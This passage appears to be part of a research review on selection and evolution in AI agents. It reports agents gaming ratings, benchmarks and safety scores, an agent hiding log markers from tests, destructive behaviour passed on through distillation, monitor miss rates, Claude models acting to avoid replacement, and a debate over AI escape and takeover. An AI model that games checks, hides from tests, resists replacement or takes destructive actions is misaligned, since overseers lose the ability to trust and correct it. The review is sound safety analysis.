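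*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison using newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each agent worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and health and financial records. It received feedback on whether it had completed its tasks but not on whether it had acted safely, and it could change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then stopped the changes and compared each agent with a copy that had never changed.

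The changed agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks and the unchanged ones 35.7%. The changed agents also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged ones never did. But this exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the unchanged agent stayed safe and the changed one did not. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Even these rates come from a search for failures, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user would see one.

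Many of the failures began with a reasonable change that the agent applied too widely. For example, one agent built a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default. Changes to tools led to safety failures in 56% of the final tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* and two later papers differ on how safety declines over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evaluation rewards capability over safety unless safety is part of the fitness function. It warns that a 1% loss per generation would compound to about 40% after 50 generations, a figure calculated by assuming the same proportional loss each time. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the success rate of attacks on agents that learn from experience rose sharply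 at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety.

Shao and colleagues found that safety declined steadily in models that trained themselves but collapsed suddenly in a customer service agent. The agent behaved consistently for more than 50 rounds, so an operator who checked it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Its safety collapsed after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

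### Traits that pass through training data

A lineage can also pass on a trait through material in which inspectors can't find it. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transfer preferences through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, had it continue number sequences, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often.

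In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a teacher, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then produced 400 plans for safe tasks such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word or tool related to deletion, then trained a student, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining plans.

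The researchers tested the student on tasks in which deleting something was possible but unnecessary. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, did so in 11.2%. Another language model checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and removed only one, and the transfer of destructive behaviour did not fall.

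It remains unclear what carried the bias. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the training run, so which plans survived may itself have carried information. If so, the collection could be harmful even if every plan in it was harmless on its own. But the bias also transferred with larger models for which the filter kept most of the plans.

The effect is unstable. In a simpler test where actions were not executed, three students that differed only in their random starting conditions chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of cases. Students almost always obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything. Students also did not inherit destructive behaviour from a teacher trained to show it only after a trigger phrase, although that teacher's training may have been too weak.

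*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such transfer is general. LoRA trains a small adapter instead of all of a model's weights, and the adapter's rank determines its size. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen in training, which lowered the rank-32 figure to 12.9%.

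Dang and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so their results can't show whether the deletion bias would survive full training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but as Nief and colleagues point out, OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for customers.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models than within the same one. That difference does little to protect a lineage whose members all descend from one model. More data can also strengthen the signal of a hidden trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 training examples to 8.5 with 60,000. When the researchers excluded the first word or word fragment on which teacher and student differed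 in each example, the measure still rose from 1.1 to 7.1.

This would matter for lineages in which each generation trains on its predecessor's work, but it doesn't affect agents that modify only their scaffold, because their weights stay frozen.

### Automated tests or human judgment

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated measures, such as benchmark scores, instead of human judgment. A talent for misleading people would then no longer help agents reproduce, but they could still game the benchmark, as Harris concedes. The agent that dropped its markers and the program that returned an empty list both defeated automated tests.

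Replying to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators judge a system by its behavior. This limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures, a problem that automation would not solve. If an agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will reveal no failure, but about ten would occur in a million uses. An operator would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Ofria's programs did not.

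The two positions are compatible because Harris addresses the traits that a test rewards, while Müller and colleagues address the failures that it misses. However, they differ on the role of people. Human inspection can find tricks that a score doesn't reveal, as it did with the missing markers. But if an inspector's verdict determines which variants reproduce, looking harmless to the inspector helps a variant reproduce. Operators can reduce this problem by using what inspectors find to repair the test or stop the run, rather than as another score.

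### Held-out tests, safety scores and audits

Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, can expose variants that suit only the tasks used to select them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. Much of its improvement was therefore general. The best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%, so its gains carried over less well. But neither benchmark would reveal an agent that had become careless with private data.

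A held-out test also loses its value if the operator uses it to choose survivors. Suppose 100 agents would each solve half of all possible tasks, and the operator tests them on 50. The top scorer will get about 68% by luck alone. The operator would have to test that agent on new tasks to find out whether it is any better than the rest.

Adding a safety score to the selection criterion gives safe behavior a reproductive advantage, but the effect depends on the formula. If the operator adds the share of tasks solved to the share of harmful requests refused, an agent that solves 75% and refuses 90% beats one that solves 60% and refuses 99%. A minimum refusal rate of 95% would reject the first agent however many tasks it solved. The safety test also has to keep useless agents from scoring well, since an agent that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Dang and colleagues therefore included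 tasks that required deletion alongside tasks that forbade it.

Agents can game a safety score too. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents for accurate reporting of tool use, a property related to safety. The experiment produced both a partial solution and a fake one, and the fake one scored higher. Selection on a safety score is therefore most useful where agents can't edit anything the score depends on. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

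Auditing ancestors can show when a trait appeared and which edit introduced it. It can also catch slow declines. If each generation is 1% less safe than its parent, an alarm set to sound when a child is 5% worse than its parent will never sound. An alarm with the same threshold that compares each agent with the lineage's founder will sound in the sixth generation. This requires the operator to keep the founder in working order and run it on the same tasks, as Das and colleagues did with their unchanged agents. Their comparison shows that the changes as a whole caused failures. To attribute a failure to a particular edit, an auditor would need another agent that differs from the failing one only in that edit.

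Auditors can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its code. Das and colleagues built a monitor that did this for Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools. This is because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool it calls.

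Hidden inheritance further limits audits, because the training data may contain nothing suspicious. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, where a bias can become visible, and recording which models taught which.

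## Whether competition among AI systems favours selfish ones

An operator who breeds agents with a single test can fix the test if it proves faulty, but no one can do this for a whole market. Customers, rival companies, hobbyists and armed forces all affect which AI systems people keep, copy and develop further, but none of them chooses the overall result. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among AI systems is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish ones. Critics agree that AI systems evolve but deny that this has to make them selfish.

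### Hendrycks's argument

The argument starts from Lewontin's three principles of natural selection. AI systems vary, because users want different things and developers build systems with different goals and abilities. They inherit traits, because developers base new versions on old ones and imitate successful competitors. They also differ in fitness, because some attract more users and imitators than others. Natural selection will therefore act on them.

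The next premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense. Several such traits could help an AI system spread. A system can win customers by seeming useful, even if it isn't. One that is built into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is likely to last longer. An agent that breaks the law whenever it can escape detection has more options than one that never does.

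Hendrycks then argues that people will not do enough to counteract this. Companies and armed forces that hand decisions to AI systems will beat those that hold back, so competition will push them all to give up control. Hendrycks also does not expect the systems to become cooperative in the way some animals are. Animals mostly help relatives, which share their genes, or partners that can return the favor. People are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer systems that surpassed them at everything.

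Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. This conclusion depends mainly on the claim that selection favours selfishness, because Lewontin's principles do not determine which traits will spread.

### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute this step in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's principles, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because owners often kill dogs that attack people, or keep those dogs from breeding. Hendrycks had treated the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it determines whether the population becomes selfish.

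They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Godfrey-Smith calls the space formed by these dimensions a Darwinian space. Typical animal populations are close to its fully Darwinian corner. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

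AI development differs from typical natural selection in three ways. Developers borrow ideas from one another, so traits pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. Changes often come in large leaps. And intelligent designers guide both which variants arise and which survive.

The first two differences offer little protection. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which helps them spread resistance to antibiotics. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an AI system might likewise work out which functions it needs in order to replicate, then find and add the code. Large leaps could also bring a harmful trait sooner. The case against Hendrycks therefore depends on the third difference, the guidance of selection, which Boudry and Friederich themselves regard as the most important factor.

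They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some owners have bred dogs for fighting.

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control alone, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Boudry and Friederich can still use the word to mean control over copying. But that control does not guarantee that breeders get the traits they want, and the traits are what matter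 for Hendrycks's argument.

### Whether markets can breed for safety

Market competition might produce selfish AI systems that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

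They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will struggle to list all the ways it can fail, and that engineers understand large AI models much less well. They answer that many uses also bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders succeeded for millennia without understanding heredity. But breeders sometimes got unwanted results, such as poisonous potatoes.

A third difference, which may matter more, is that passengers fear plane crashes and can tell which airline was responsible, while customers may enjoy an AI assistant's flattery and may not notice how dependent on the assistant they have become until they try to leave. The aviation record supports Boudry and Friederich where customers or regulators can recognize a harmful trait and punish the company responsible, but it is weaker evidence about traits that please customers or escape their notice.

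Another objection is that an AI system might understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Natural selection could be the cause only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers finding an effective response, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

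Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved to play dead during tests, are a small precedent for part of this process. They show that selection can produce concealment in programs that were not selfish to begin with, and that an attentive breeder can stop it.

### What both sides consider dangerous

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could well evolve to seek dominance and resist people who tried to switch them off. A rogue actor might start such a contest deliberately, or one might start by accident.

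Domestication does not rule this out. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, but many have done so anyway.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control might not evolve blindly either. A system that understood itself could plan its own changes, and a superintelligent one would have little reason to leave them to chance. This suggests that natural selection would describe the process poorly, but it does not make the outcome safer for people. Several such systems might also compete, in which case none would control the overall result, just as no single company controls a market.

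### The threat argument of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in their components, their learning rules and the conditions in which people deploy them. They worry most about the ecosystem scenario, in which no one sets the criterion for which systems survive. They point out that even very simple self-copying systems have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

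As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, this danger does not require superior intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems and people also depend on some of the same resources, so a system that replicated efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

A weakness of the breeder scenario is that developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. A farmer who breeds cows for better milk doesn't have this problem, because each new generation is as easy to control as the last.

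Boudry replied in July with a commentary in the same journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a longer version of the same case. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in the journal, and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds to their answer.

### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues think current research is moving toward the ecosystem scenario, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry objects that people chose the system's benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduces on its own. Boudry's description is accurate. Even in HyperAgents, where agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, people still fixed the evaluation and ran the computers.

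In their reply, Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. A transition would also require copies to persist, pass on their changes and compete for many generations. The experiments are therefore more relevant to whether such evolution could start than to whether it has started.

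The two sides also disagree about a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew in advance how new diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route beforehand. Neither reading of the analogy provides an estimate of how soon AI might evolve out of control.

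The reply also cites its three authors' agreement with Hendrycks as grounds for alarm. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they had read Hendrycks's paper and used it in their argument.

### Whether human breeding can fail

One argument is that breeders who judge AI systems by their behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved long before anyone understood genes. But a dog with a rare fault can harm only those near it, whereas a company can run a million copies of an AI system that all share one.

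Boudry uses chess computers to argue that cognitive ability does not bring a drive for dominance. Programmers have selected these machines for strength for decades, and they now far surpass the best human players without having become harder to control. Boudry concludes that a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs support this point about motives, but they are weak evidence about control because their skill is useless outside the game. An agent that gets better at programming, by contrast, may also get better at finding flaws in the software that confines it. Müller and colleagues are mainly concerned with a system's abilities, while Boudry is mainly concerned with its motives. Breeding for ability could make any failure of control more serious even if it left the system's motives unchanged.

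Müller and colleagues also hold that current models already deceive people, and that this gives the models leverage. Boudry thinks the models only appear deceptive, because they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a rogue AI if given one. In Boudry's view, a real deceiver must have something to gain, as a moth does when false eyes on its wings scare off predators. A deployed language model gains nothing, because deceiving people has no effect on its future copies.

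This may be true of many chatbots, but it is not true of lineages in which an agent's test scores determine how many descendants it has. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its log raised its chance of becoming a parent by doing so. Like the moth, it needed no wish to deceive. Boudry accepts that selection could produce this kind of deception if the trait were heritable and deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations. But Boudry argues that the opposite has happened so far, because companies retrain models that seem deceptive.

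### What the record of computer viruses shows

If AI systems did escape and evolve, they would be hard to eliminate. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect removal favors the copies best at surviving it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading without permission, along with 100 copies of a resistant variant. In each round, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the resistant ones, and each surviving copy then makes two more.

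| Round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 150 |
| 2 | 900 | 225 |
| 3 | 27 | about 340 |

The defenders have cut the number of copies by more than 99.9%, but 93% of those left are now resistant. The number of resistant copies grows by half each round and passes a million after 23 rounds.

The example also shows that control need not be perfect. If the defenders removed more than two thirds of the resistant copies each round, that variant would die out too. They would have to stay above this threshold for every new variant.

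Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. Hackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, even though some viruses change their own code to avoid detection. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI systems could help hunt escaped ones. Boudry thinks a system could win permanently only if its abilities rose extremely fast.

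Decades of experience with computer viruses offer limited reassurance because they reveal little about programs that could redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most of these viruses have no source of variation, and people write the new ones. A virus that alters its code to hide is closer to a program that redesigns itself, but hiding is a much narrower ability than writing a better successor.

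The comparison with parasites is also limited, because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out with them, whereas a competitor can survive the loss of its rival. AI systems are more like parasites for now, since they need people to maintain their computers and power supplies, but that dependence could change. Boudry notes that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but replies that escaped AI systems would face other AI systems as well as people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not discuss computer viruses in their reply.

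### What the precautionary principle supports

Müller and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They appeal to the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, which says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

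Boudry objects that the principle counts the harm a technology might do but neglects the harm of going without it. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of coal and other fuels whose pollution kills people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is more open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but doubts that technical AI experts are the right people to judge whether machines will develop drives of their own.

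The declaration's wording supports less than Müller and colleagues conclude from it. It requires measures to be cost-effective, which means comparing their costs with the harm they might prevent, and planning for the worst case does not by itself involve that comparison. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents easily meets the cost-effectiveness requirement, because few useful applications need agents that copy themselves without permission. Boudry supports such a ban too. Stopping all research on self-modifying agents would sacrifice much more, so it would need better evidence that controlled research leads to uncontrolled evolution.

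### Many breeders and two million models

Müller and colleagues also question whether any one party acts as the breeder. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and change it, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. They think this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Even if the original company selects for obedience, a platform may later select for engagement, or a criminal for hacking skill.

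Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still artificial selection. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan. Because breeders want different things, Boudry expects AI systems to develop in many directions rather than converge on selfishness. Systems bred for engagement may do harm, as cigarettes do, but Boudry would blame the companies' pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution.

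In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) study what happens when many people modify models without a common plan. They collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models, and used the links between models to build family trees. A typical descendant is a model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. One tree begins with an IBM model and has 147 members across five generations. Only two of the IBM model's eighteen children had children of their own.

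The researchers compared the models' descriptions, which include the license, languages and intended task. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. If each child had changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, so the developers must have tended to make similar changes.

The license changed in 15% of the 320,065 pairs of parent and child models with recorded licenses. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in an order that matched the direction of 84% of these changes. Licenses mostly moved from restrictive terms toward more open ones, sometimes violating the parent's conditions. For instance, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who shares a modified model to pass on the same agreement, but descendants of Gemma models most often switched to licenses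 without that requirement.

Descendants also listed fewer languages, and the changes strongly favoured English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Shorter documentation could make it harder to trace how a lineage acquired a trait.

These results weaken Boudry's expectation that different breeders will select for different traits. Hugging Face has very many breeders, yet licenses, languages and documentation all changed in consistent directions. The license changes also suggest that conditions attached to a model can disappear as others copy it.

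But the study does not show that competition favored these traits. It measured how children differ from their parents, which belongs to the redesign term of the Price equation. To measure selection, the researchers would also have had to test whether models with open licenses or short documentation left more descendants. Laufer and colleagues offer market pressure as a hypothesis, but developers' habits or the website's default settings could explain some of the same patterns. Readers also cannot tell from the descriptions whether the models became more obedient, flattering or manipulative.

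### Whether customers reward obedience, flattery or dependence

Boudry sees companies, regulators and consumers pushing strongly for helpful, obedient AI systems, so much that some have become annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Obedience and flattery can easily go together, since both give customers what they want at the moment, but they no longer do when a customer would benefit from hearing that a plan is bad.

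Shao and colleagues tested a customer service agent that learned to grant refunds to earn high ratings, pleasing customers at the expense of the company it served. The test shows that ratings can reward the wrong behavior. Because the learning took place within one agent, it doesn't show whether such agents would win a larger share of a market.

Assistants that make customers dependent on them can spread even if no customer likes being dependent. Suppose two assistants are equally useful, but one stores its customers' records in a format that no rival can read. If that assistant loses 10% of its customers each year and the ordinary one loses 30%, after five years it has kept 59% of its original customers, compared with 17% for the ordinary one. If developers build new products from the more successful assistant, they may copy the format too.

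Whether this counts as selfishness depends on the definition. In Hendrycks's sense it does, because the trait helps the assistant spread while harming its customers. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition for advanced agents, under which a selfish agent has its own survival as an unconditional goal. The assistant has no such goal, and its makers may only want to keep their customers. Domestication is therefore a better argument against expecting AI systems that seek power than against expecting products that are hard to give up.

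### Which observations would favor each side

Hendrycks's first three premises are well established. AI systems vary, pass on traits and leave different numbers of descendants, as both the Hugging Face family trees and the experiments with self-modifying agents show. The remaining premises are predictions about what competition will do, and evidence could support or undermine each of them.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
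|---|---|---|
| Markets spread traits that harm users | Among equally useful products, those that are hardest to leave gain customers, and their successors keep the trait | Customers or regulators reject such products, and their successors lose the trait |
| Breeding for ability weakens control | More capable systems get around the same safeguards more often | They do so no more often, or less often |
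| Escaped copies can evolve | Copies persist for many generations and inherit changes that help them spread | Copies soon die out, or persist without inheriting useful changes |
| Removal breeds copies that defenders cannot stop | Some variants keep growing despite repeated removal | Defenders make every variant they find shrink |

Companies and researchers could test the first two predictions now, using sales records and controlled comparisons between models. The other two are harder to test safely, because a realistic test would need the kind of self-replicating agents that both sides want to keep contained. Simulations can help, but their results depend on how closely the simulated defenses match real ones.

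## Who makes the selection decisions today

Before a commercial AI model reaches customers, people give it computing power, write tests to guide its development, and approve its release. Customers then choose whether to use it, and eventually the company withdraws it. Some of these people have formal authority over which models continue, while others can only influence those who do.

Commercial models are variants in a looser sense than self-editing agents are. A company usually builds each new model with code, data and methods from earlier ones, even when it trains the weights from scratch.

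### From the benchmark to the customer

| Decision | Formal authority | Practical influence |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whoever adopts the benchmark | The benchmark's authors |
| Which variants get computing power | The company's managers | Researchers, and agents that suggest experiments |
| Whether to release a model | The company's managers | Outside evaluators, trial users, competitors |
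| Whether to use it | Customers | The company, through prices and default settings |
| When to withdraw it | The company's managers | Customers who protest or leave |

People who write benchmarks can influence which agents survive in lineages they have never heard of. Academic researchers wrote SWE-bench, which Zhang and colleagues later used to choose parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 2024, OpenAI hired programmers to screen out unfair or unclear tasks from the benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and several of its successors then used the remaining tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, to select agents.

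A decision about one model can also redirect computing power to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Managers had decided to restrict Astra, but researchers looking for other uses for the computers helped determine which models gained.

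Outside evaluators can inform a release without having authority over it. Under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR drafted a summary of its conclusions, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of another assessment, their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Evaluators in this position can persuade or embarrass a company if it lets them publish.

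### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much users can influence these decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly, a problem the ratings had not revealed, but they lacked the authority to stop the release. People in a trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it on April 25. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, so OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards called the release the wrong decision.

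On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it, but only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, without success.

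The usage figure is weaker evidence of what users wanted than it seems. OpenAI had already made a newer model the default and limited GPT-4o to subscribers, and both decisions would have reduced its use whatever people thought of it. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

Users kept the model available for six more months. OpenAI reported that their feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways of adjusting a model's tone. Users therefore influenced the selection criterion for later models, even though they could not save the variant they preferred. They could not run that variant themselves because OpenAI had never published its weights. If it had, as the developers of many models on Hugging Face have done, users could have kept copies running after the company withdrew its own.

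### What Anthropic promised its retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about how the company should develop and use later models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

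One reason Anthropic gave for preserving model weights was safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and a model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to do so. Anthropic also mentioned users who value particular models, researchers who may want to study old ones, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally.

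In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its own retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users who had become attached to a model. Anthropic wrote a procedure and published a support page. The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave Opus 3 a blog after the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections.

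These models had influence only because Anthropic asked them and chose to agree. The requests were also easy to grant, so granting them doesn't show what the company would do if a model objected to something profitable, such as the release of its successor. And a model's answers depend partly on how the company trained it, so they are uncertain evidence of what the model would want, if it wants anything.

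Granting models' requests to keep running could become a form of selection. If a company regularly kept models running longer because they pleaded well, and built new models from them, pleading would spread whether or not it reflected a real preference.

Someone could return to a retired Claude model's preserved weights later, as with a variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. But the Darwin Gödel Machine gives almost every archived variant some chance of becoming a parent, while a retired Claude model gets descendants or computing power only if Anthropic decides to provide them. Preservation therefore makes retirement reversible without giving the model any fitness.

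### How much of the work agents do

The two companies measure the contribution of agents differently, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success on delegated tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude led | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
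| Anthropic: share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better delegation. "Leading" at Anthropic means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude. The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

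Agents are much better at some parts of research than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on. The company says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

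Even a small amount of output can matter, because one good idea may redirect months of work. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

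### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at these changes. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing roughly 15 employees.

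METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it had no comparable company without AI assistance to use as a check on the remaining causes.

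The acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Much faster progress is therefore possible while people still make the main decisions, but they have to make them more often.

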